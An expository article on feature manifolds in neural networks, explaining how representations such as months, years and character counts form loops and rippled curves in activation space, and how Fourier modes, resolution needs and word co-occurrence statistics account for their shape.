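# Feature manifolds in neural networks: shape and distance in activation space

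## What a feature manifold is, and how its shape differs from its distances

A feature manifold is a curve or surface formed by a neural network's internal values as some property of the input varies. For example, when a language model (a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text) reads the names of the twelve months, the values it computes for them can fall in calendar order around a loop. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, an overview by the interpretability research company Goodfire, collects many such cases, including loops for the days of the week, open curves for years and for a character's position in a line of text, and smooth surfaces for colours in image models. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies feature manifolds, tries to reconstruct the algorithms inside trained networks.

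A loop of months may be a plain circle or may twist through several more dimensions. Twisting changes the distances between the months, but they still form a loop. Shape and distance are therefore separate properties of a feature manifold, and much of the research concerns distance.

### Activations, directions and dictionaries

A neural network processes its input in layers. At each layer, it produces a list of numbers called activations. A list of *d* numbers can be treated as a point in a *d*-dimensional space, called the layer's activation space, or as a vector from the origin to that point. In Mistral 7B, an open language model often studied in this literature, the space has 4,096 dimensions.

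A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a text being in French or a picture containing a dog. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), by Nelson Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, gave what became the standard account. In this account, each feature has its own direction *W*ᵢ in activation space and a strength *x*ᵢ, and the activation vector is the sum *x*₁*W*₁ + *x*₂*W*₂ + … over the features present. A typical layer begins by taking weighted sums of its inputs, so a later layer can detect a feature stored this way with a single weighted sum.

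A space of *d* dimensions has only *d* mutually perpendicular directions, but it can fit far more nearly perpendicular ones. Superposition uses these directions to store more features than there are dimensions. Each active feature slightly interferes with the reading of the others, but the scheme works because few features are active at once. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, cite a classical result that if at most *k* of *m* features are active, a number of neurons proportional to *k* log(*m*/*k*) is enough, provided the decoding may be non-linear. For ten active features out of a million, that expression is about 115.

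Sparse autoencoders are designed to undo superposition. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) defines one as a small network that turns an activation vector *x* into a long list *z* of non-negative coefficients, most of them zero, and rebuilds *x* as *zD*, where the rows of *D* are a dictionary of directions. Training minimises the squared error of the rebuilt vector plus a penalty that keeps *z* sparse. The dictionary can be very large (Anthropic trained one with 13 million entries), but each entry is a single direction, so the dictionary can represent a curve only by splitting it across several entries.

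### Shape and distance on a circle of months

A manifold is a space that looks like ordinary flat space in a small enough neighbourhood of each point. A curve looks locally like a line, and a surface looks locally like a plane. We use the term slightly more broadly here, so that a curve may also have ends. The topology of a manifold consists of the properties that don't change when it is stretched or bent without tearing or gluing, such as its number of pieces, its loops and its ends. Two spaces have the same topology if there is a homeomorphism between them, which is a continuous one-to-one match whose inverse is also continuous. A circle is homeomorphic to a crumpled rubber band but not to a piece of string, because the string has ends.

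*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) treats a feature as a set of possible values with a distance between them. If the network assigns a different direction to each value, and does so continuously, the set of directions is homeomorphic to the set of values (given a mild technical condition on the set of values). An interval of values, such as years, then becomes an open curve in activation space, a circle of values, such as hues, becomes a loop, and *m* separate values become *m* separate points. These conditions don't determine how long the curve is or how close together its parts lie.

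Measuring distance requires a metric, a rule that gives the distance between any two points. If the twelve months are equally spaced on a circle of radius 1, neighbours are 30 degrees apart. The straight-line distance between two months is the length of the chord between them. The on-manifold distance, also called geodesic distance, is the length of the shortest path along the curve, which here is the shorter arc. Many studies instead report cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular directions and −1 for opposite ones. For vectors of length 1, it carries the same information as straight-line distance, because the squared distance is 2 minus twice the cosine.

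We can bend the circle by giving each month four coordinates. The first two place it on a circle of radius 0.89, as before, and the other two place it on a smaller circle of radius 0.45 that the months go around twice a year. Every vector still has length 1, and the months still form one closed loop that never crosses itself.

| Months apart | Cosine, plain circle | Straight-line, plain circle | On-manifold, plain circle | Cosine, bent loop | Straight-line, bent loop |
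|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 0.30 | 1.18 |
| 3 | 0.00 | 1.41 | 1.57 | −0.20 | 1.55 |
| 4 | −0.50 | 1.73 | 2.09 | −0.50 | 1.73 |
| 5 | −0.87 | 1.93 | 2.62 | −0.59 | 1.78 |
| 6 | −1.00 | 2.00 | 3.14 | −0.60 | 1.79 |

Neighbouring months are further apart on the bent loop than on the plain circle, and January is almost as far from June as it is from July. The bent loop would work better for a network whose task depends on telling adjacent months apart but depends little on the difference between five months and six.

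The on-manifold distances on the bent loop are all 1.26 times those on the circle. A match that preserves on-manifold distances, up to one overall change of scale, is an isometry, so the two loops are isometric even though their straight-line distances disagree. Uneven spacing is what breaks an isometry. The years 1900 to 1999 in GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, are a real case: Modell and colleagues found them in almost perfect chronological order along one curve, but with recent years spread further apart than early ones. The curve has the topology of a time line without its distances. (The same paper contains a theorem on when the two kinds of distance do agree.)

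Straight-line distance and cosine similarity also depend on a fixed notion of length and angle in activation space, which topology does not need. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, sort common measurements by which changes of coordinates leave them unchanged. An arbitrary invertible linear map keeps straight lines straight and planes flat but can change angles and lengths, so it may turn a circle into a long ellipse. Rotation with uniform rescaling preserves angles, and rotation without rescaling also preserves distances.

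This matters in practice because some parts of a network can undergo such maps without changing its output. In attention, the mechanism by which a language model compares positions in a text, the comparison is a product of a "query" vector and a "key" vector. One can stretch all the queries and shrink all the keys to match without changing any output. Yao and colleagues conclude that an angle measured among queries or among keys is a property of one way of writing the model down, not of what the model computes. The same stretching does not change the residual stream, the running list of activations that each layer reads and adds to. Most measurements of feature manifolds come from the residual stream, so this particular objection does not apply to them.

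There are also alternatives to the ordinary metric. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) measures the distance between activations by how distinguishable their resulting next-word predictions are. Two points far apart in a straight line can be close on this measure if they lead to similar predictions.

### Addition, scaling and angle

The account of features as single directions did not obviously allow for a circle of months. *Toy Models of Superposition* referred readers to an appendix on multidimensional features, but Anthropic never published the appendix. Two years later, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) reported circles for days and months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, and argued that not every feature lies along one line.

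Chris Olah, who worked on *Toy Models of Superposition*, replied in a July 2024 note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). Olah wrote that the old definition combined two claims, that features are one-dimensional and that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense. He drops the first and keeps the second, which amounts to two properties.

- **Composition as addition.** When several features are present, their vectors add.
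- **Intensity as scaling.** When a feature is present more strongly, its vector grows longer and keeps its direction.

Olah considered a third requirement, that a weighted sum should recover a feature's intensity up to some noise, but left open whether to adopt it. Addition and scaling matter more than dimension because the field's methods depend on them. Most interpretability work could continue with small changes if some features turned out to be two-dimensional, but if vectors did not add and scale, even the meaning of a network's weights would be in question again.

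Both properties constrain what a feature manifold can look like. Addition works if the manifold lies in directions perpendicular, or nearly so, to those of other features, though Olah notes that this condition is sufficient but not strictly necessary. Scaling is more restrictive. As the intensity of March varies, its point moves along a ray from the origin, and every position on that ray still represents March. The same holds for each month, so the whole loop shrinks towards zero as the intensity falls, or possibly towards a shifted zero if the layer adds a constant. Because length represents intensity, a change of meaning, such as from March to April, has to be a change of angle.

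Modell and colleagues express the same picture as a formula, in which an activation is a sum over the features present, Σ ρ·*v*. Here ρ is a non-negative strength and *v* is a unit vector that moves along the manifold as the feature's value changes. If *v* is constant, the formula reduces to the older account of one direction per feature. Engels and colleagues found something close to this cone of rays in GPT-2. The direction in which the day, month and year vectors varied most usually corresponded to an intensity, which appeared as the radius of the circle.

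Older evidence from linear probes and steering vectors still holds under the new definition. A linear probe is a weighted sum of activations fitted to detect some property, and a steering vector is a vector that researchers add to the activations to change the output. Each deals with one fixed meaning at a time, along one ray. In the manifold definition, that ray belongs to a family in which no ray is privileged over the others.

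Papers still use "linear" in different senses, so those that seem to disagree about whether representations are linear may not disagree about any measurement. Engels and colleagues now accept that their circles are linear in that they lie in a low-dimensional flat subspace, and non-linear only in that this subspace has more than one dimension. Goodfire uses "linear" for the older view that each concept has one direction.

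### What the later principal components hold

Much of the later work on distance starts from a conjecture made as an aside in Anthropic's July 2024 note. Nearby points on a manifold are nearly parallel by definition. With twelve months on a plain circle, the cosine between neighbours is 0.87. With 365 dates on the same circle it is 0.9999, so a small amount of noise would make 3 June indistinguishable from 4 June. A network may need sharper distinctions. Olah therefore suspected that "feature manifolds may be embedded in more complex ways than their topology suggests" to achieve a particular distance metric.

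Researchers can't plot 4,096 dimensions, so they usually use principal component analysis and plot only the first two or three components. The first component is the direction along which a cloud of points varies most, and each later one is the direction of greatest remaining variation perpendicular to those before it. Each component accounts for a share of the total variance. Olah warned that the components left out of the plot may be essential to the geometry rather than noise, even when the plot shows a clean circle.

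The bent loop in the table shows how this could happen. Its first two principal components hold 80 per cent of the variance and form a perfect circle, so a researcher who looked only at those two would report a plain circle of months. The other components hold only 20 per cent of the variance but supply 48 per cent of the squared straight-line distance between neighbouring months, because they change quickly from one month to the next.

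The note offered no experiment for this, and it appeared in an update meant to be read like a colleague's thoughts at a lab meeting. It refers to an earlier toy model by Olah and Joshua Batson, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023). They placed many features around a circle, let each input activate those near a random angle, and varied how finely a small network had to resolve the angle. Modell and colleagues quote the conjecture and credit it to the May 2023 note, but the sentence they quote is in the July 2024 note.

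Evidence from language models came later. Engels and colleagues had shown the day and month vectors of Mistral 7B as circles in two dimensions. Modell and colleagues rescaled these vectors to length 1 and added a third principal component, along which the loops weave up and down. This was not visible in the two-dimensional plot. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, represents the number of characters so far in a line of text. Topologically, a count from 1 to 150 is an interval, but the curve that represents it ripples through the six principal components required to capture 95 per cent of the variance.

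Neither result shows that every late component matters. In text embeddings (vectors that summarise whole passages), Modell and colleagues had to keep only the first few components before distances matched those on a simple calendar or colour wheel. They doubt that the discarded components were noise, since these often had clear structure. They plausibly guess that the components reflect relations between dates or colours that a simple circle leaves out.

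### One continuous feature or many single ones

If every point on the loop has its own ray, one could describe the months as twelve ordinary one-dimensional features that happen to lie in a ring. Olah also raised this question and proposed looking for continuity. If a model represents "midnight on Tuesday" at a point between Tuesday and Wednesday, then the space between the days is meaningful, and it is more natural to describe the days as a single feature with a continuous value.

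Engels and colleagues ran nearly this test. They gave Mistral 7B phrases for each day of the week, such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday", and projected the layer 30 activations onto the first two principal components of the activations for the plain day names. The plain day names had clustered at seven corners with nothing between them. The activations for the "very early" phrases shifted towards the previous day, and those for the "very late" phrases shifted towards the next.

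This is good evidence that intermediate positions carry intermediate meanings, but it does not rule out a separate feature for each day. If "very late on Tuesday" activated the Tuesday direction and, weakly, a separate Wednesday direction, their sum would also land between the two days, on the chord joining them. With seven evenly spaced days, the middle of that chord is only a tenth of the radius inside the circle, which would be hard to see in a scatter of points.

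The same paper also gives a statistical criterion. A multidimensional feature is reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into two parts that are statistically independent, or into parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude, for example, are independent, while dog breeds that each have their own direction are never active together. A feature that cannot be split in either way is irreducible. A circle is irreducible because, however it is rotated, knowing one coordinate narrows the other to two possible values. Real data satisfy neither condition exactly, so the researchers compute degrees of reducibility, and they concede that the result is possibly subjective.

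A ring of months in a plot is not, on its own, evidence of a continuous feature. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to compress and rebuild lists recording which of 10,000 words occur in a stretch of Wikipedia text. Each month was a separate yes-or-no entry, and nothing in the set-up referred to the time of year as a quantity. The directions the network learned for the twelve months still formed a circle in their first two principal components, because the names of neighbouring months tend to occur together.

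Prieto and colleagues call such features presence-coding, because a linear classifier can detect whether each is there. A value-coding feature has a numerical value, such as an angle or a coordinate, that a weighted sum can recover. The researchers propose distinguishing the two types by checking whether the features' arrangement mirrors which ones occur together in the data. In one experiment, a network learned to judge the compass direction between pairs of American cities, a task that requires their coordinates. Each pair appeared only once, so no two cities were correlated. The learned vectors still formed a map, from which a probe could accurately place cities it had never seen (*R*² of 0.98, where 1 is perfect). The test is less conclusive for months in ordinary text, because months both co-occur in seasonal patterns and have an order that is useful for calculation.

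The two descriptions may also be compatible. In the character-counting study, ten dictionary features each respond to a range of counts, and together they trace the curve closely. Gurnee and colleagues treat the features and the curve as complementary views of the same object, and use whichever suits the question.

### How literally to take the word "manifold"

No one has shown that real activations meet the strict definition of a manifold. A manifold has the same dimension everywhere, and a smooth one has no corners, pinches or branches. Twelve month names give only twelve points, and the researcher draws the curve through them. Even 150 character counts give only 150 average vectors, each with noise around it. In a footnote, Bhalla and colleagues say the word "manifold" is "partly convention" and "partly hope". They use it to mean a curved, low-dimensional structure on which activations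 appear to lie. They take the strict definition as a working assumption and call it an open problem whether real representations satisfy it.

Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, tested the assumption on a related object and rejected it. They examined the vectors that a language model assigns to its tokens (words and word fragments) before any processing, and counted how many other tokens lie within a given radius of a chosen one. Near a point on a manifold of dimension *D*, the count grows as the radius to the power *D*, so it follows a straight line of slope *D* on logarithmic axes. A significant change of slope signals an irregularity. Around the token "#" in GPT-2, where the test found no irregularity, the slope was about 53. All four models they tested (GPT-2, Llemma 7B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B) had tokens at which the hypothesis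 failed, many of them word fragments. A failure can mean a true break in the structure or merely very sharp curvature.

The result concerns the whole vocabulary, with every feature mixed together. The months can still lie along a smooth curve even if the vocabulary as a whole is not a manifold. The result does count against assuming smoothness across an entire activation space, and *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) cites it as a reason to assume only that small neighbourhoods of related meanings lie near one or a few smooth surfaces. Even that weaker assumption needs checking for each individual feature, such as the month.

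## Why networks bend simple shapes into extra dimensions

A network can represent a quantity with 150 possible values in anywhere from one to 150 dimensions of activation space. Using more dimensions keeps the values farther apart but leaves less room for other features. A curve that ripples through a handful of dimensions is a compromise. The mathematical explanation for the curve's shape is fairly complete, but the evidence that trained networks arrive at it for that reason is weaker.

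### Features around a circle

The question first came up with image models. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) reports that one layer of InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, represents the orientation of curved edges with about ten neurons, each of which responds most strongly to a particular orientation. A neuron's response fades gradually as the curve turns away from that orientation, and together the neurons cover the whole circle. Because orientation is a circular quantity, the network could instead have represented it with one neuron for the angle, or two for its sine and cosine.

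Olah and Batson built the toy model in Anthropic's May 2023 note to find out why a network would represent a continuous quantity with separate units like these. They reused a small network from *Toy Models of Superposition*, which compresses a long list of numbers into a few dimensions and then rebuilds the list, replacing any negative output with zero. In the original experiments, the entries of the list were independent features. Olah and Batson instead spaced a large number of features evenly around a circle. For each training example they picked a random angle *θ* and a strength *m*, and gave the feature at angle *φ* the value

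*x*(*φ*) = *m* cos((*φ* − *θ*)/*ℓ*) if |*φ* − *θ*| ≤ *ℓπ*/2, and 0 otherwise.

The number *ℓ* is the length scale. With *ℓ* = 1, an example activates every feature within 90 degrees of *θ*, so any two examples share some active features unless they lie exactly opposite each other. With *ℓ* = 1/9, an example activates only the features within 10 degrees of *θ*, so two examples more than 20 degrees apart share none. Rebuilding the list correctly therefore requires distinguishing smaller differences in angle as *ℓ* shrinks.

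In Olah and Batson's experiment, the network broke the circle up into discrete units, although the training examples favoured no angle over any other. They call this "emergent discretization" and speculate that it may be what researchers mean when they talk about features. They describe the results as "extremely preliminary", and saw hints that the discretisation at the smallest length scale was a failure of optimisation, in which case better training would remove it. The experiment does not settle why curve detectors exist. Its more durable contribution is the length scale, an adjustable number for how finely the network must tell values apart.

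### One dimension, or one for each value

Gurnee and colleagues set out what goes wrong at either extreme, using the character counts from 1 to 150.

The simplest scheme places the counts along a ray from the origin, each a distance *δ* beyond the last. The network can tell 41 from 42 through the noise only if *δ* exceeds some threshold. But the vector for 150 is then 150 times as long as the vector for 1, and such a range of lengths causes problems elsewhere in the network. Shrinking *δ* shortens the vectors but makes neighbouring counts indistinguishable.

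Normalisation makes it harder to keep points on a straight line apart. Before most of its computations, a language model rescales the activation vector to a roughly fixed length, which preserves only its direction. All the points on a ray from the origin share one direction, so if the vector held nothing else, they would all land on the same spot. Points on a line that misses the origin have different directions, but even an infinitely long line spans at most 180 degrees. Spread over that angle, 150 counts would be 1.2 degrees apart on average, and the outermost ones would need very long vectors. On a circle centred on the origin, they would be 2.4 degrees apart, and every vector would have the same length.

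At the other extreme, each count could have its own perpendicular direction. Every pair of counts would then be equally far apart, but the scheme would use 150 dimensions for a single quantity. It would also make small errors as bad as large ones. If the network estimated 42 when the true count was 43, the resulting vector would be as far from the correct one as the vector for 120 is. Small errors seem to be normal. Gurnee and colleagues trained probes to read the count from Claude 3.5 Haiku after layer 1, and the probes were typically off by about five characters, which the researchers take as a sign of noise in the representation itself.

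A better arrangement would make each count's vector similar to those of the few counts the network might confuse it with, and perpendicular to the rest. A graph of similarity against the distance between counts would then have a narrow hump and be flat elsewhere. Producing this hump exactly still takes many dimensions, so in practice it matters how the hump changes when only a few are available.

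### Deriving the ripples

Gurnee and colleagues answer this for points evenly spaced around a circle, which simplifies the algebra because a circle has no ends. Let *f*(*d*) be the desired cosine similarity between two points *d* steps apart, and let *X* be the *n* × *n* matrix of desired similarities between all *n* points. Each row of *X* is the row above shifted one place to the right, with the last number wrapping around to the front, so *X* is a circulant matrix.

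The eigenvectors of a matrix are the patterns that it rescales without otherwise changing, and the eigenvalues are the scaling factors. For a circulant matrix, we can always take the eigenvectors to be waves around the circle, known as Fourier modes. Mode *k* consists of cos(*kθ*) and sin(*kθ*), which go through *k* cycles in one trip around the circle. Its eigenvalue measures how much of that wave *f* contains:

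λₖ = Σ *f*(*d*) cos(360° × *kd*/*n*), summed over *d* = 0, 1, …, *n* − 1.

These eigenvalues determine the points' coordinates. A typical mode *k* places the points on a circle of radius √(2λₖ/*n*), which they go around *k* times, while mode 0 adds a constant that every point shares. Using all the modes reproduces *X* exactly. Keeping only the modes with the largest eigenvalues saves dimensions, and no other set of vectors with the same number of dimensions comes closer to *X* in total squared error.

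For example, suppose each of twelve points has similarity 1 to itself, 0.5 to its two neighbours and 0 to the rest. The formula reduces to λₖ = 1 + cos(30*k*°), which gives 2, 1.87, 1.5, 1, 0.5, 0.13 and 0 for *k* = 0 to 6. Matching these similarities exactly takes eleven dimensions, one for mode 0, which is constant, and two for each of modes 1 to 5. Keeping only modes 0, 1 and 2 takes five. The table shows the cosines after every vector is rescaled to length 1, with three- and seven-dimensional versions for comparison.

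| Steps apart | Desired cosine | Cosine, 3 dimensions | Cosine, 5 dimensions | Cosine, 7 dimensions | Straight-line distance, 5 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.03 | 1.21 |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.35 | −0.11 | −0.09 | 1.49 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.02 | −0.16 | 0.06 | 1.52 |
| 5 | 0.00 | −0.21 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 1.39 |
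| 6 | 0.00 | −0.30 | 0.15 | −0.07 | 1.31 |

In five dimensions, the similarity drops below zero at three and four steps and then rises again on the far side of the circle. This rebound, called ringing, leaves opposite points closer together (1.31) than points a quarter turn apart (1.49), whereas on a plain circle opposite points are always the furthest apart. The mode 1 coordinates alone still put the twelve points in order around a circle, so the curve closes after one trip without crossing itself, and its topology is unchanged.

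Ringing occurs because a narrow hump on a flat floor requires both fast and slow waves. The fast waves sharpen the peak and cancel the undulations of the slow ones everywhere else, so the undulations remain when the fast waves are missing. The same effect occurs in signal processing, where a sharp pulse acquires ripples on either side after a filter removes its high frequencies. The three-dimensional version of the example has no rebound because it is only a circle shifted away from the origin. In seven dimensions, the similarity swings back and forth more often, but by smaller amounts.

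The bent loop of months in the previous section was this construction with modes 1 and 2 and radii chosen by hand.

A fast mode moves a long way between neighbouring values, but mode 2 alone would put opposite points in the same place, just as a minute hand alone does not show the hour. The slow modes separate those points. If *r*ₖ is the radius of mode *k*, the length of the curve is 2π√(Σ *k*²*r*ₖ²). For vectors of length 1, a plain circle has length 2π. Three modes of equal radius, which take up six dimensions, make the curve 2.16 times as long, so the 150 counts sit about 5 degrees apart rather than 2.4.

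The same analysis helps explain the toy model. Each training example is a hump around the circle, so the full set of examples (at one strength) traces a loop in the high-dimensional space of input lists, and that loop also has Fourier modes. At *ℓ* = 1, the coarsest setting here, mode 1 accounts for 84 per cent of the loop's variance and mode 2 for another 15 per cent, so the loop is a slightly rippled circle. At the shorter length scale of *ℓ* = 1/3, mode 1's share falls to 30 per cent, and the loop has more ripples than a few dimensions can represent.

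### How well the derivation fits a real model

Gurnee and colleagues found ringing in Claude 3.5 Haiku in three sets of vectors for the character count: the average activations, the weights of their probes and the directions in their dictionary. In each set, similarity becomes negative as the counts move apart and then positive again. In probes trained after each of the first four layers, the similarity hump narrows with depth while the secondary rings grow taller. A narrower *f* should have this effect when the number of dimensions stays small.

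Fourier modes also describe the curve reasonably well. They explain at most 10 per cent less of its variance than the same number of principal components, which by definition explain as much as possible. Some shortfall was likely, since the counts form an interval rather than a circle and are unevenly spaced, with higher counts closer together than low ones, an effect called dilation.

The paper calls rippled representations "optimal", which is correct only in the sense that they match a similarity pattern the researchers assumed with the least total squared error. The assumption is sensible, but the researchers did not derive it from the model's training task.

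A rippled curve could come from a need for fine resolution or from the statistics of which words occur together in the training data. We can't tell which from the ripples alone, because any similarity pattern that depends only on separation around a circle has Fourier modes as its eigenvectors.

### A hundred points on a sphere

The derivation gives the best arrangement by algebra, but a network reaches its arrangement through many small adjustments. To see whether ripples also arise gradually, Gurnee and colleagues simulated 100 particles on the surface of a sphere in three to eight dimensions. The particles have a fixed circular order, and each attracts the six nearest on either side in that order and repels all the others. At each time step, the forces move the particles, and the program then puts them back on the sphere.

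In six dimensions, the particles settled into a rippled loop whose similarity matrix has two clear rings. Narrowing the zone of attraction or adding dimensions made the loop bend and ring more. As the number of particles grows and the zone shrinks, the loop increasingly resembles a space-filling curve, which passes through every part of the available space.

The force law in the paper's appendix does not quite match this description. There, the attraction between particles *d* places apart is proportional to 1 − (*d* − 1)/2, so the force is zero for the third neighbour and repulsive from the fourth onwards. Either the formula contains a misprint or the particles attract fewer neighbours than the text states. The general point probably still holds, because both versions pull close neighbours together and push distant particles apart.

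With only three dimensions, the particles can form a curve like the seam of a baseball, which goes around the sphere once, swinging up and down twice on the way. The simulation tends to get stuck here because a typical curve on an ordinary sphere crosses itself, and the particles cannot easily untangle it. The researchers recommend starting with a wide zone of attraction, so that the particles form a great circle (the largest circle that fits on the sphere), and then narrowing it. Running the simulation in four dimensions before switching to three also works.

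Gurnee and colleagues compare the seam with the three-dimensional plots that Modell and colleagues made for colours, dates of the year and years of the twentieth century. The curves are alike in how they bend, rather than in their topology as Gurnee and colleagues write, since a baseball seam has the same topology as a plain circle and the years form an open curve. The bending is roughly what we would expect from the first two Fourier modes. Plotting the twelve-point example with both coordinates of mode 1 and one coordinate of mode 2 also gives a loop that rises and falls twice. A seam in a plot of three principal components is therefore a sign that mode 2 is present, but it gives little evidence about faster modes, which the plot leaves out.

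The pattern also appears for quantities other than line length. When Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku large synthetic tables, the vectors for row number and column number showed both the ringing and the seam. They trace one of the earliest observations of the pattern to the vectors that GPT-2 learned for token positions, which form a rippled spiral.

### What linear maps can do with a bent curve

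Besides improving resolution, bending a curve into extra dimensions lets a later layer compute more functions of the value with a weighted sum.

If the value *t* lies along a straight line, every weighted sum of the activations is a multiple of *t* plus a constant, so it can rise or fall with *t* but cannot peak in the middle. On a plain circle, a weighted sum gives a single broad wave that can peak anywhere.

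Suppose a later layer needs to detect the solstice months, June and December, and ignore the equinox months, March and September. June and December are opposite each other on the circle, so any weighted sum of the circle's coordinates, averaged over the two months, equals its value at the centre. The same is true of March and September, so no weighted sum can be high for both months of one pair and low for both months of the other. Once the curve includes mode 2, a single coordinate can be high for the solstice months and low for the equinox months.

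Extra modes also make it easier to detect a particular value. If all vectors have length 1, a weighted sum whose weights point toward March drops by 0.13 between March and April on a plain circle. In the twelve-point example, the drop is 0.23 with five dimensions and 0.37 with seven, so a March detector can tolerate more noise.

The extra dimensions matter most when the network has to compare two quantities. Attention compares vectors by taking their dot product. If two counts lie on a line, their dot product is the product of the counts, which grows with either count and doesn't peak when they match. On a rippled circle, the dot product peaks when the two values are equal. A linear map can also shift every point along the curve by the same amount, which moves the peak to any chosen difference. In the five-dimensional example, the map that advances every point by one step rotates the mode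 1 pair by 30 degrees and the mode 2 pair by 60 degrees, and leaves the constant unchanged. Claude 3.5 Haiku uses a map of this kind to detect when a line of text is almost full.

Gurnee and colleagues point out that a generic bent curve, such as one from the particle simulation, may separate nearby values and show clear ringing, but no linear map slides it along itself. Such a map does exist for both the Fourier construction and the curve in Haiku. This suggests that resolution does not fully explain the shape of Haiku's curve, and that the comparisons later in the computation also help determine it.

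### Ripples in curve detectors

InceptionV1 was a natural place to look for ripples outside language models, because the orientation of a curve is circular. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) had already applied sparse autoencoders to the network's early layers and found curve detectors that filled gaps in the known set. A month after Olah's conjecture in Anthropic's July 2024 note, Gorton published a post on the curve detectors as a manifold. Gurnee and colleagues credit this post with the observation of the kind of ripples Olah had predicted.

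*Structuring Sparsity* (2026) reports a similar result with a different tool, a dictionary whose entries are small subspaces, called blocks, rather than single directions. One block stayed active for every orientation and reconstructed the whole circle as a single connected loop, while individual neurons and ordinary sparse autoencoder features each responded only to a narrow range of orientations. The analysis also found higher-order Fourier modes, the faster waves that produce ripples.

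This supports the prediction, although the curve detectors' known behaviour made ripples very likely. If each of the ten detectors' responses were an exact cosine wave, together they would trace a plain circle as a curve turned through all orientations. But a detector that is silent for at least half of all orientations cannot have a cosine response, and its hump must contain faster waves. The half-circle hump of the toy model already puts 15 per cent of the variance into mode 2, and a narrower wedge puts in more. The ripples in InceptionV1 are thus largely another description of Cammarata and colleagues' 2020 finding that the network has many narrow detectors where two broad ones would have been enough to record the angle.

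## How the statistics of the training data set the shape

Months that are close in the calendar tend to be close in text. "January" appears near "February" about as often as "November" appears near "December", and more often than it appears near "August". *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) shows that in simple language models this regularity is enough to produce the circle of months, the curve of years and the ripples in both. The paper uses much of the algebra from the previous section, but the similarities between values come from word counts instead of from a need for resolution.

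### From word counts to coordinates

A word embedding model gives each word a single vector, whatever sentence the word appears in. Well-known examples such as word2vec learn only from how often pairs of words occur near each other. Let *P*ᵢⱼ be the probability of finding words *i* and *j* in the same short stretch of text, and *P*ᵢ the overall frequency of word *i*. For unrelated words, *P*ᵢⱼ equals *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ. Karkada and colleagues measure the departure from this with a matrix

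*M*ᵢⱼ = (*P*ᵢⱼ − *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ) / ½(*P*ᵢⱼ + *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ).

The entries of *M* lie between −2 and 2 and are zero for unrelated words. A pair of words that co-occurs three times as often as chance has an entry of 1, close to the logarithm of 3, and in general *M* is a good approximation to the logarithm of *P*ᵢⱼ/(*P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ).

Karkada and other colleagues showed in 2025 that training word2vec is roughly equivalent to finding vectors whose dot products match *M* as closely as possible. If the vectors have *d* dimensions, the best solution uses the *d* strongest eigenvectors of *M*. A word's coordinate on each principal component is its entry in the corresponding eigenvector, multiplied by the square root of the eigenvalue's magnitude. With enough dimensions, the same rule applies to the part of *M* that covers a single group of words, such as the months.

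The central assumption is that *M*ᵢⱼ depends only on how far apart the two words are in time or space within such a group. The paper calls this translation symmetry, because moving both words along the calendar by the same amount leaves *M*ᵢⱼ unchanged. This symmetry makes the matrix for the months circulant, so each coordinate of a month's vector is a sine or cosine of the time of year, as in the previous section.

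### Closed loops and open curves

In Wikipedia, the co-occurrence of both months and years falls off roughly exponentially with their separation. Suppose the whole calendar, or the whole run of years, stretches from −1 to 1, and co-occurrence at separation Δ*x* is proportional to exp(−Δ*x*/*σ*). The number *σ* is the range of the correlation, the separation at which it has fallen by a factor of about 2.7. For many evenly spaced values, a wave with wavenumber *k* (which makes *k*/π cycles over the whole range) then has amplitude

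*a* = √(2*σ* / (1 + *σ*²*k*²)).

The formula is the same for months and years, but the permitted values of *k* differ. The calendar is periodic, so each wave must complete a whole number of cycles in a year. Each frequency appears twice, as a sine and as a cosine. The range of years has two ends, so its waves don't have to meet this condition. Karkada and colleagues solve this case separately and find one wave at each frequency, with a number of cycles that is generally not whole.

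The table lists the first six principal components for *σ* = 1. At this value, the correlation falls by a factor of 2.7 over six months, or over half the range of years.

| Component | Calendar: cycles | Calendar: share of variance | Years: cycles | Years: share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 29% | 0.65 | 45% |
| 2 | 1 | 29% | 1.05 | 20% |
| 3 | 2 | 8% | 1.56 | 9% |
| 4 | 2 | 8% | 2.02 | 6% |
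| 5 | 3 | 4% | 2.54 | 4% |
| 6 | 3 | 4% | 3.02 | 3% |

Because the amplitude shrinks as *k* grows, the first components are the slowest waves. Plotting the first two gives a circle for the calendar and an open horseshoe for the years. The third calendar component completes two cycles a year, so adding it bends the circle into the seam-like loop described in the previous section.

### How well the prediction fits

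Karkada and colleagues trained embeddings on 2.72 billion words of English Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 25,000 words. They estimated *σ* from the word counts and compared the predicted curves with the embeddings of the months, the 365 calendar dates and the years 1700 to 2020. The frequencies and relative amplitudes matched well. The overall scale usually didn't, because the simple version of the theory assumes that *M* has no negative eigenvalues, and in practice about half are negative.

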